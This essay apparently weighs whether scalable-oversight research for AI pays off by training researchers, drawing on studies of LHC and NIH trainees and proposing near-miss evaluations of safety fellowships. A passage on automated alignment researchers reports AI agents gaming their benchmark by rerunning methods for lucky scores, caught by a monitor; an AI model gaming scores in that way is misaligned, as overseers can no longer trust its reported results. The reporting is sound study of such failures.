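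The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator near Geneva that costs billions of euros and has no predictable commercial application. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) compared its costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025 in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*. They estimated that about 36,800 students and postdoctoral researchers would train there, and valued the training at the extra pay it would earn them over their careers.

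The figure for extra pay came from a survey of 384 current and former students and fellows, whose first results appeared in Catalano, Del Bo and Florio's *Human Capital Formation at LHC* (2015). Those who had already found jobs thought the LHC had raised their salaries by 9.3% on average. Florio and colleagues added 2.5 percentage points because some former students had moved into better-paid sectors such as industry. They applied the combined 11.8% to a 40-year career and discounted later earnings at 3% a year. The result was €5.5 billion, or about €150,000 per person.

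The collider's benefits exceed its costs only because of the training. Total benefits are €16.4 billion and total costs are €13.5 billion, but without the training the collider would lose €2.6 billion. The result therefore depends on the salary premium, which was estimated from what a few hundred people believed about their own pay. On the same assumptions, the collider would break even with a premium of about 5.6%.

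Florio and colleagues say they would ideally have compared former students with similar people who had not worked at the LHC, but most of the students had arrived too recently. So respondents had to guess what they would have earned elsewhere, much as fellows do when a safety programme asks whether they needed it. Current students expected almost the same premium as former students reported. Florio and colleagues take this as a sign that young physicists are well informed about salaries, but both groups may have shared a belief, whether or not it was accurate. *A 'LHC Premium' for Early Career Researchers* (Camporesi, Catalano and colleagues, 2016) found that learning at the LHC was associated with higher salary expectations, but this too is evidence about what people expected to earn.

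Even a perfectly measured salary premium would be a poor measure of safety work. If a researcher left METR for a better-paid job improving a chatbot, her raise would count as a benefit of her training, while an engineer's pay cut to join a government institute would count as a loss. The LHC analysis counts the higher pay of people who left research as a benefit of the collider. Salaries can also mislead within science. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* cites a study in which people who took a postdoctoral post in a biomedical field earned less over their lifetimes than those who didn't.

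### Doctors who applied during the Vietnam War

Between 1965 and 1975, young American doctors competed for two- or three-year research posts at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Many had little interest in research but applied because the posts counted as military service. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed 1,929 doctors who took up a post and 1,146 who reached the interview but did not take one up. They could identify the second group because an archivist had found index cards that everyone thought had been destroyed.

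After training, 69% of the attendees took research jobs, compared with 46% of the others. Part of that gap came from selection, since applicants who had already published were more likely to get in. The researchers estimated each doctor's chance of admission from his record, then gave more weight to those whose admission or rejection was unusual given that record. In the simplest version of the method, a rejected doctor who had an 80% chance of admission counts five times, because only one in five doctors like him was rejected. One who had a 20% chance counts 1.25 times. The weighted groups then have similar records.

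Attending the programme raised the chance of starting in a research job by an estimated 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the method. Attendees published 93% more papers than non-attendees before weighting and 68% more after, so selection on recorded qualifications accounted for over a quarter of the apparent gain.

Weighting cannot correct for anything the interviewers noticed that was missing from the records. Azoulay and colleagues accept this but doubt that the interviewers could see much that the records missed. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got in largely because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. In another case, lawmakers forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and those students did about as well as their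 classmates.

Much of the programme's effect seems to have come from drawing doctors into research. Among those who began their careers as researchers, the differences in output between attendees and non-attendees were much smaller, in some cases about half as large. This comparison is only suggestive, because the programme helped determine who became a researcher. Doctors who stayed for three years published 101% more than non-attendees, and those who stayed for two published 48% more, but supervisors may have kept the most promising people longer.

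The study also offers a way to test whether people used what they had learned. The NIH was known for connecting laboratory findings with the treatment of patients, so the researchers used subject keywords and citations to look for that approach in later papers. Attendees were more likely to publish clinical trials that built on laboratory research. Prestige could help someone get a job, but it would hardly change how they designed a trial. For oversight, an evaluator could count how often former participants' later work gave a dishonest party a real chance to win. A revised version by Azoulay and colleagues adds that attendees mentored more people who became successful researchers, which would matter a great deal in a field short of supervisors.

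### Applicants on either side of a funding line

The NIH scores grant applications and mostly funds those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a sudden difference in their later careers is probably due to the grant. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study everyone who applied for such a grant between 1980 and 2000. A grant led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

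Their companion paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found an increase of only 7% from the NIH's standard research grant. Jacob and Lefgren suggest this may be because researchers who miss one grant find another. If so, the comparison measures the grant's advantage over the next best source of money, which is useful to a funder but is a poor measure of the value of having any research funding at all. Paper counts also don't show whether grant holders became better researchers or just had more time to write.

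*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* studies careers, which are more relevant to the talent reply than papers are. Among people who applied for NIH fellowships between 1996 and 2008, receiving one raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points.

Some training funding appears to have had no measurable effect. According to *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, Russian grant winners in medicine improved no more than rejected applicants. Combining the Russian data with studies from four other countries showed a small gain, but the paper attributes it to young scientists who were already productive and becoming more so. In the United States, *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) found that postdoctoral researchers stayed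 in their posts longer after the NIH's budget grew, but how much they published did not change significantly.

A near-miss comparison can also produce an unexpected result. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH research grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups were similar on ten measures beforehand, and the grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Yet among those who stayed active, 16.1% of the papers that the near-miss group published in the first five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

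Wang and colleagues also estimate that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over ten years. To check whether the losers looked better only because the weaker ones had left, they removed enough winners with poor records to equalise the dropout rates. The remaining losers still did better than the remaining winners.

If MATS applicants showed a similar pattern, someone who compared only those still working in AI safety might conclude that rejection makes better researchers. A study of the talent effect therefore has to include the people who left and count them as adding no safety researcher to the field. Rejection can also discourage people or make them try harder. A near-miss comparison measures the effect of being accepted rather than rejected, which may differ from the effect of having the programme at all, because without the programme nobody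 would have been rejected by it.

### A near-miss comparison for safety fellowships

The evaluation specialist who found no comparison group at any of 17 safety training programmes proposed using the applicants they had turned away. With some safeguards that she and others suggested in the discussion, the study would work like this:

1. The evaluator defines success and publishes the planned analysis before seeing any results. The suggested measure is full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
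2. The programme retrieves old application scores. It asks past applicants for consent or documents another lawful basis for using their data, and the evaluator reports no individual's results.
3. The evaluator finds the admission line and takes the applicants just above and just below it.
4. Someone who doesn't know who got in looks up everyone's career on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Nobody has to answer a survey.
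5. The evaluator compares the share in safety work on each side. If the share rises steadily with the score, the evaluator fits a line on each side and measures the jump between them at the cutoff.

Suppose 60% of applicants just above the admission cutoff and 40% of those just below it end up in safety work. The difference is 20 percentage points, but some accepted applicants will have declined their places and some rejected ones will have got in later. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second took part, participation differs by 80 points. Dividing 20 by 0.8 gives an effect of 25 points for applicants whose participation depended on the admission decision.

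The method assumes that reviewers can't rank applicants precisely near the cutoff. One senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers suggest that this assumption is realistic. The average rating hardly changed over time, but individual ratings changed considerably, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "below average".

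At MATS, mentors choose the fellows, and they may use the same score to mean different things. An engineering manager in the discussion described a hiring round that failed because the interviewers disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and the final scores hid that disagreement. Such differences are a serious problem for an analysis that treats all the scores as one scale. It would be better to compare each mentor's last accepted applicant with the first one that mentor rejected. Where two people scored an application, the gap between their scores would also show how reliable the ranking was.

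A former selector for ML4Good objected that the admissions cutoff isn't arbitrary when a programme admits everyone above a set standard, though he thought the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates usually differed little. He was more concerned that a near-miss comparison would leave out the best few participants, who he thought accounted for most of the programme's value. The comparison indeed can't measure the programme's effect on them, so it would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether to close the programme. A lottery among the best applicants could measure the effect on stronger candidates. MATS objected that even slightly worse choices could waste its best mentors' time.

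MATS also noted that its most important results, such as new organisations, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. This delay is a problem for a new experiment, but much less so for a study of old applications, since people who applied in 2022 have had four years to find work. Some effects take longer still. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) found that longer service in a 1930s American training scheme raised lifetime earnings but did not improve employment or wages in the short term. An evaluator of safety fellowships should therefore repeat the count after several years and record who is supervising others by then.

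Comparing accepted applicants with near-misses also cannot detect displacement. If an accepted applicant gets a job at METR ahead of an equally good near-miss, who goes to work for a bank, the measured effect of the fellowship includes the whole difference between them.

### How many people would it take?

Small groups can differ by chance. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expect. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

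*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

*p*₁ is again the share of participants who reach safety posts, while *p*₀ is now the comparison group's share. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the shares are 60% for participants and 40% for the comparison group, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 people in each group.

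| Participants in safety posts | Comparison group in safety posts | People needed in each group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 20% | 20 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 57% | 50% | 793 |

Slightly more exact formulas give 97 instead of 95 and 388 instead of 385. A regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score.

A 20-point effect would be very large for a short project. The NIH programme for doctors had about that effect on research careers, but it lasted at least two years and was based at one of the world's best medical research centres. The NIH fellowships raised the chance of a later award by about 7 points, as in the last row of the table.

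The five oversight papers traced earlier had 36 authors, 24 of whom already worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. A study comparing the 12 newcomers with 12 other researchers would have about one chance in six of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%. Only a much larger difference, such as 90% against 40%, would be reasonably likely to show up. Including all 36 authors would raise the chance of detecting the 20-point difference to about two in five, but would mix newcomers with people who were already in the field.

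MATS could learn more from its own records. If each cohort had 20 suitable applicants on each side of the admission cutoff, five cohorts would be enough to detect a 20-percentage-point effect, and about 20 cohorts would be enough for a 10-point effect. These figures are for the whole programme. If one fellow in ten worked on oversight, a study of oversight alone would need ten times as many cohorts. Pooling data from several fellowships would help, but the result would be an average across programmes that may differ widely.

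### A study of oversight research

No single comparison can answer the whole question, but an evaluator could combine three.

The first would match newcomers on oversight papers with newcomers on other AI safety papers from the same year. The evaluator would match them on seniority, earlier publications and institution, using only what was known before the project began. Each oversight newcomer could have several matches, which makes better use of a small group. With four matches each, about 60 oversight newcomers would be enough to detect a difference between 60% and 40%. At the number of newcomers per paper found in the five papers traced earlier, that would take about 25 papers. The study would need somewhat more, because co-authors help each other find jobs, so their careers are not independent. Papers from 2025 and 2026 would add newcomers, but those people have had little time to move.

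Everyone in that comparison did safety research, so it could show whether oversight gave people an advantage over other safety topics, but not whether safety projects in general bring people into the field. To test that, the evaluator would need to compare participants with unsuccessful applicants to the same grants and fellowships, preferably people who had applied to work with the same oversight mentors.

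For very little money, someone could find out what the 12 undergraduates in the New York debate study did next and compare them with members of the university's debate team who didn't take part. This smaller comparison wouldn't prove much because it would include so few people.

The third comparison would come from employers, and it is the only one of the three that could measure displacement. When a safety team hires someone with oversight experience, the evaluator would ask who else was on the final list and what the team would have done if this person hadn't applied. It might have hired the runner-up, advertised again or left the post empty. The evaluator would then follow the runner-up's career. Employers should answer when they make the hire, since few will remember the other candidates accurately three years later.

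Finding that rejected applicants reach safety posts as often as accepted ones would count heavily against the talent effect, provided the study was large enough to rule out an important difference. With 95 people in each group, finding no difference would still be compatible with an advantage of up to 14 percentage points for accepted applicants. With 385 in each, the margin is about 7 points, so an evaluator could reasonably say that the projects did not bring many people into the field, though they might still have made people better at the work.

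That remaining possibility would seem much less likely if former oversight researchers were no more likely than their colleagues to design tests against a dishonest model, and no better at finding flaws in such tests. An employer could compare how well the two groups find flaws by giving both the same flawed evaluation to review, without telling the graders who had worked on oversight.

If employers regularly said that the runner-up was just as good, and those runners-up then left AI safety, most of the apparent gain in posts would come from newcomers displacing equally good candidates. If newcomers who had worked on oversight papers did no better than those who had worked on other safety papers, training would give a funder no reason to choose oversight over another safety topic.

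## Would other research have trained people as well or better?

Nobody has yet compared the careers of newcomers to oversight research with those of newcomers to other areas of safety research. The work itself is easier to compare. The obvious alternatives are interpretability, model evaluation and research on the training methods developers use on the models they release.

### Four places to learn

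Interpretability researchers need a model whose inner workings they can inspect, and a small open model is enough for practice. They don't need human participants, so they can start the next experiment as soon as the last one finishes. But they have trouble telling whether a result means anything. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of illusory progress. He would test an insight by whether it helps with anything else. Some findings pass this test. Google DeepMind uses probes to help block misuse, and when Anthropic set AI agents to make a model less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with whatever its user believes), the agents used a technique that adjusts the model's internal activity.

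Of the alternatives, model evaluation offers the training most similar to oversight research. Like oversight researchers, evaluators have to write fair tasks, pay people sensibly and choose a reasonable comparison. Building the tasks is slow, but scoring each new model is then quick. Evaluators mainly miss out on practice with answers that nobody involved can check.

Work on training methods gives the fastest feedback. A beginner can train a small open model on a single graphics processor and measure the change the same day. Experience training models for release is harder to get because it usually requires working for a developer. Marks thinks many safety researchers need that experience because it keeps them from overlooking simple improvements, such as making training tasks harder to cheat on, and shows them how language models generalise. He thinks it also lets them put a new safety measure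 into production quickly when one is needed. He suggests that developers' staff rotate between this work and other safety research.

Oversight experiments with human judges are slow. The New York debate study took nearly a year. But people did most of the debating, so a university group could run something similar with little computing power.

The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has measured what people learn from any of these subjects.

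| Subject | What a newcomer practises most | Access needed | Feedback | Have developers used the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Planning for a dishonest model, testing human judgement | Judges, and a model or skilled debaters | Weeks or months with human judges | Critique to some extent, debate very little |
| Interpretability | Explaining a model's behaviour and testing the explanation | A model's internals | Fast, but hard to interpret | Some, such as probes |
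| Model evaluation | Writing tasks and measuring performance fairly | A model to test, often people to compare it with | Slow at first, then fast | Yes |
| Deployed training methods | Changing a model's behaviour without harming its abilities | A model to train, and a developer's systems for production work | Hours on small models, longer in production | Yes |

People have also become safety researchers through the other subjects. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, attended an interpretability bootcamp as a student and then interned at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Adam Kaufman went to Redwood through MATS and stayed. As evidence, their stories have the same weakness as David Rein's, because both men had already joined student safety groups.

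### If the alternative also trains people

The talent reply rests on comparing oversight research with doing nothing. A critic can instead compare oversight research with research that developers went on to use. If two projects cost the same and train people equally well, a funder should prefer the one whose findings get used.

Defenders answer that nobody knew in advance which findings developers would use. GPQA supports their point, since it has been used mainly outside oversight. A funder in 2018 who thought debate and interpretability were equally likely to produce findings developers would use had no reason to favour either.

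This is a fair defence of a decision made in 2018. It is a weaker defence of one made in 2026, when there is a record to consult. Even in 2018, it was a reason to spread money across subjects rather than to favour oversight. Some uses were also easier to predict than others. Companies were always likely to want a model that does what its users ask, so training on human feedback was more likely to be used than debate.

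But companies may do the research they obviously want anyway. Marks says that a developer can often move researchers who aren't primarily motivated by safety onto applied alignment work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a debate project and a training-methods project each add two safety posts by training people, and that each project's findings would be worth another four posts if developers used them. The debate findings have a 10% chance of being used and nobody else would have produced them, so they add 0.4 posts. The training method has a 90% chance of being used, so it adds 3.6 posts if nobody else would have found it. If there is a 90% chance that the developer's own staff would have found it anyway, it adds only 0.36 posts, and the two projects are worth about the same.

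The critic's objection is therefore strongest when developers used a finding they probably would not have produced themselves. Independent evaluations look like a better example of this than training on human feedback. Of the alternatives, they also teach the skills most similar to those learned in scalable oversight research.

### Did their later work make AI safer?

Training a researcher helps safety only if her later work makes AI safer. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers at the leading companies mostly helped make AI more capable.

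Ngo's history begins around 2018, when three oversight proposals were in circulation. Irving proposed debate. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which would combine many models that imitate people into a more capable and still safe system. Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Ngo says that in practice the three men, along with Dario Amodei, worked on training models from human feedback, which they described as a first step towards further work on oversight. By his account, that further work more or less never happened, but training from human feedback turned raw language models into products that people wanted to use.

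OpenAI's WebGPT project let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers its leader, John Schulman, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. That attracted alignment researchers including William Saunders and Jeff Wu, who both also worked on the 2022 critique paper. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and pressed his new colleagues to take language models seriously. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, which Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant, the forerunner of Claude, as a way to tackle alignment directly.

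Ngo argues that researchers wanted to do important work and found reasons to justify it. They could say that someone else would do it anyway, though that person was often another safety researcher at a rival company. They could also say that progress now would use up easy improvements and prevent a more abrupt jump later. Such claims about what would otherwise have happened are hard to disprove, and colleagues were reluctant to accuse each other of self-deception. Ngo's main conclusion is that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power", and that neither can a community that fails to hold them accountable. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world.

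Five of the six oversight authors with a recorded later safety post (Amodei, Christiano, Irving, Leike and Saunders) also appear in this history as contributors to chatbots or larger models. Rein is the exception. Someone working from a list of alumni would count all six as benefits.

Christiano had defended safety teams at developers several years earlier, soon after he left OpenAI. He wanted strong teams to apply the best available alignment methods to the most advanced models, because they would learn what the work takes in practice and earn standing with their colleagues. He argued that if alignment turns out not to be extremely hard, people could still fail by doing a poor job under pressure at the decisive moment, and that an experienced team is the best protection against this. If it is extremely hard and needs big new ideas, someone inside the company will still have to test those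 ideas and get them adopted. He said he had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to start such an effort.

Ngo has also defended the work on human feedback. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a model trained on human feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times larger without that training. Beth Barnes pointed out that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of those particular raters, but Ngo says this doesn't change his point much.

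Marks's reply to Ngo is the most detailed. He said that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and that he ought to change course if those choices had done harm. But he thought Ngo had listed the downsides and assumed the benefits were close to zero. He argued that many of the faults that annoy an AI product's users are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will nearly always help sales too. He added that current models mostly don't cause the havoc they could. He also thought starting with human feedback was good science, because if debate had seemed to work, researchers would have needed the simpler method as a baseline to tell whether the arguments helped or the human ratings alone explained the result.

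Ngo replied that much of what has gone well was luck. When another commenter pressed him on the size of the harm, he accepted that he couldn't show that the costs exceed the benefits, because that depends on the same kind of counterfactual he distrusts when others rely on it. He also softened his position somewhat after learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the companies, had welcomed an early paper on human feedback because its researchers measured where their method failed. Ngo wrote that the work had perhaps been "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad in hindsight.

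Neither side has shown whether the net effect was good. Christiano is right that people learn things from working on the best models that they can't learn elsewhere, and Ngo gives good examples of the same know-how speeding up the companies' products. Ngo's critique matters most for people who learned oversight inside a developer, as two thirds of the five papers' authors did. It applies much less to Rein, who went from a university to an independent evaluator.

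### Automated researchers against 28 people

Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on weak-to-strong training at OpenAI, have since used that experience at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they and Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same kind of problem to AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on it and closed 23% of the gap between a weak model and a well-trained strong one. Nine copies of Claude then closed 97% of the gap in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also beat the human baseline on new mathematics and coding tasks, but it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

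The larger comparison came in August, from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. On Anthropic's blog the same study has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each one, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, waited for an AI monitor to approve its code, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was

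closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which punishes uneven results. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

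The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They were paid $150 an hour and had up to eight hours to write a proposal. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas on seven of the failures and implemented them. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference in 30 further runs. That doesn't show that human ideas are useless, since every agent had read the published research.

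Anthropic cautions against treating this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts per failure, so it will be partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues say that researchers at leading developers might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human proposals closed an average of 20%, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

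The study doesn't test whether people can improve an idea after watching it fail, which is most of what a researcher does. It also leaves out choosing which failure to work on, noticing one that has no benchmark yet, and running an experiment with human participants. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks because a score can settle whether a fix works, and they name scalable oversight as an example of research where this is much harder. They also didn't test whether people are better than AI at catching a dishonest researcher. A monitor based on Claude found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of it consisted of rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

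So the ability to think of training methods for a known problem may lose value quickly, especially when an agent costs about $4 an hour. The ability to judge whether to believe a result should keep its value longer. Anthropic expects that checking experiments could replace coming up with ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. That favours people who have run oversight experiments or evaluations over those who have mostly tuned training methods. But the April agents were also doing oversight research, and they did well because weak-to-strong training produces a single number. A debate study with human judges is harder to speed up, since the judges still have to read the arguments.

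Progress between April and August was also fast. In the later study, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. At that pace, a researcher's skills will probably stay useful for less than ten years, even though the April method failed in production.

### The case for spending on people in 2026

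Coefficient Giving has a team that tries to increase the number of people working to prevent global catastrophes, mostly from AI. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2026 one of its grantmakers argued that this work is still underrated, because someone who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles her own lifetime contribution and may need only a little time to do it. She thought many new recruits to organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute would achieve more by helping to start or shape a training programme.

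Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work on such risks. When asked an open question about the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were named most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. An open question is better than one that asks people to credit a particular programme, but the survey covered mostly people who were still pursuing this work. Including people who attended the same groups and then chose other careers would have lowered the figure.

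One sceptic, who expects AI to overtake top human experts by about 2028, guessed that half of those starting in AI safety over the next year might never catch up with AI systems at research. He would already spend less on attracting beginners. Others replied that newcomers will use the same AI systems to learn faster, and that some start doing useful work in under a year. Another reply was that people in AI safety do most of their good by explaining the risks and helping others respond to them, and very little through their research. That may be a good reason to fund people, but it does little to justify funding oversight projects, because a year of debate experiments is an expensive way to prepare someone for policy work.

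Other sceptics worry that programmes train people for work that makes AI more capable. Someone at MATS answered that its alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, and estimated that one new safety researcher offsets perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers. Ngo would dispute both figures. He thinks people drawn in by alignment have advanced capabilities far more than equally clever people in the mainstream, and many of the people he cites had safety job titles at the time.

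The survey also weakens the case for oversight research because the most common influences were student groups, careers advice and conferences, all of which can attract people without any experiments. If the aim is to bring people into the field, these are probably cheaper than a research project. Research has a stronger case as a way to teach skills, but the supervisor may matter more than the subject. A newcomer might well learn more on an evaluation project with an attentive mentor than on a debate project whose leader is too busy to read their work. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thinks that people doing safety research should spend more time helping others into the field, because the two kinds of work support each other.

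## Is the talent argument a rationalization?

A rationalization here means a reason someone adopts because the original reason failed. Suppose a team spends two years on an oversight protocol, no developer wants it, and the team's leader then says the real point was to train her two junior researchers. If she would never have mentioned them had a developer adopted the protocol, she is rationalizing. Even so, the project may have made them excellent researchers.

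The leader's motive does affect how much a listener should learn from her claim that the training effect is large. Suppose the listener thinks a large effect and a small one are equally likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the leader would claim a large effect nine times in ten if it were large and six times in ten if it were small, because she needs a defence either way. Her claim should then raise the listener's probability of a large effect from 50% to 60%. The same claim from an outside evaluator who would make it nine times in ten if the effect were large, but only one time in ten if it were small, should raise that probability from 50% to 90%.

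Nobody has published the retrospective argument for oversight research, so we can't accuse a particular author of rationalizing. We can still check whether the people who started this research expected training to be part of the return, and whether the argument could have turned out to be false.

### What people said beforehand

In 2019, a year after the debate proposal, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI safety needed social scientists. Debate depends on how well people judge arguments, and few machine-learning researchers knew how to run experiments on people. Irving and Askell made this case four years before the New York debate study, but they were describing how social scientists could help the research. They didn't present the research as a way to train people for other teams.

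Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal, which introduced sandwiching, is much closer to the talent argument. She worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, but she was giving her own view and said the organisation was very unsure whether to prioritise such work. She listed three ways the work could reduce the risk from advanced AI: it could build practical know-how and infrastructure, improve the general situation by the time much stronger systems arrived, and raise the chance of finding or confirming a lasting solution.

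She then compared this work with other kinds of alignment research and said that, "maybe most importantly", it had more room to grow. In her view, theoretical work was foggy and seemed to require unusual taste, and much mainstream safety research was mathematically dense. Her kind of project mostly needed software engineering, common sense and patience with human contractors. She thought that a strong generalist with a software background could retrain in 6 to 12 months, that several such people could work under one experienced lead, and that the field might eventually account for 1% or 5% of all machine-learning activity. At the time, only a few organisations offered such jobs.

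Cotra also considered how pioneering this work could help careers, by producing impressive demonstrations and so raising the standing of people who worried about AI risk. She called that a real consideration that could tip the scales, but said she "wouldn't support it purely as a career-boosting tool".

OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, with $10 million for outside research on supervising systems more capable than people. It told applicants they needed no previous experience in alignment and offered graduate students one-year fellowships. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project followed in 2025. It describes alignment problems in terms that specialists in complexity theory, game theory or cognitive science can recognise, which is a way of recruiting people who already have research careers.

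### Was training really the aim?

The early advocates were interested in bringing people into the field before the protocols disappointed, which clears them of the simplest charge, that they invented this interest afterwards. Cotra wrote about growing the field before most of the experiments with human judges took place, and OpenAI looked for newcomers while its superalignment team still existed.

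It also made sense to think early about what a failed project leaves behind. In a comment on a draft of Cotra's proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. A funder who believed that would have been careless to value a project only by its findings.

However, the stated aim differs from the benefit that defenders would now claim. Cotra expected newcomers to join the effort to align models that know more than their supervisors. In the talent argument, the newcomers leave that effort and use their skills on something else. Nobody would count a field's growth as a success if its methods went unused. By "know-how", Cotra meant knowing how to make techniques such as human feedback work. A researcher would be able to use some of it on an evaluation team, but she did not base her argument on that.

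A critic can add that Cotra listed several benefits, and the longer such a list is, the more likely it is that at least one item will look right a few years later. If a proposal names five independent benefits and each has a 30% chance of appearing, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. A defender who then says "we predicted this" is telling the truth, but the prediction was fairly safe. Cotra did at least say which benefits mattered most, ranking growth high and career advancement low.

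Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different doubt at the beginning of the debate, in 2021. He thought the know-how was reasonably likely to appear by default. Cotra partly agreed and claimed only a modest effect. She said she was thinking of speed, and guessed that without a push from people worried about AI risk, the work would come a couple of years later and there would be less of it.

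The dates also limit which research each statement can be used to defend. Cotra's proposal can't show why anyone chose to work on debate in 2018, and the Alignment Project can't show why anyone ran a debate study in 2023. The case that training was part of the plan is strongest for the sandwiching experiments that followed Cotra's proposal and for people whom the Fast Grants brought in. The graduate fellows would be a good group to track because OpenAI was openly looking for newcomers and their start date is known.

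### What would have counted as failure?

Cotra gave sandwiching experiments a clear failure condition, which is that the non-experts don't match the experts' judgments. She told Yudkowsky that this made progress very easy to recognise. One commenter wanted to make the condition stricter by keeping the experts, and any data from them, completely out of the training process. Cotra agreed and said she should have stressed this more. Otherwise a team could train the model on the experts' knowledge and report a success.

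None of the early statements includes a comparable condition for training. Cotra did not say how many newcomers should be working in the field by 2024, or what she would conclude if there were fewer. That is normal for a research proposal, and few young fields could have given a sensible number. The omission becomes a problem only when someone later uses training to answer the charge that the research failed, because almost any career can then be counted as a success.

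The table compares a loose way of counting successes with a rule that someone could have written down at the start. Under this rule, a newcomer counts as a success if she has a full-time post on a frontier safety team two years after her project ends.

| What she does next | How a loose defence could describe it | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs evaluations at METR | She took her skills to a safety team | Success |
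| Studies interpretability on a developer's safety team | She learned to do research | Success |
| Stays at a university and works on debate | The field has grown | Failure |
| Joins a developer's product team | The company now has someone who cares about safety | Failure |
| Goes to work for a bank | Nobody mentions her | Failure |

The rule is crude. It counts a professor who trains ten students as a failure, and it is arguably too generous to the METR recruit who would have ended up there anyway. But unlike the loose version, it can return an unfavorable result. Which rule is used matters less than writing it down before looking anyone up.

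Defenders could still do this for people who started in 2025 or 2026, since few of those careers have had time to develop. It's too late for the older projects, because defenders already know about David Rein and Beth Barnes and could easily write a rule that fits them.

### Would any project that employs people do?

An argument proves too much if it also supports conclusions its defenders would reject. "It trained people who later did useful work" is true of many failed software companies, of military service, and of Rein's work at Cohere before he joined New York University. If that is enough to justify a debate project, it also justifies nearly every job a capable person has held.

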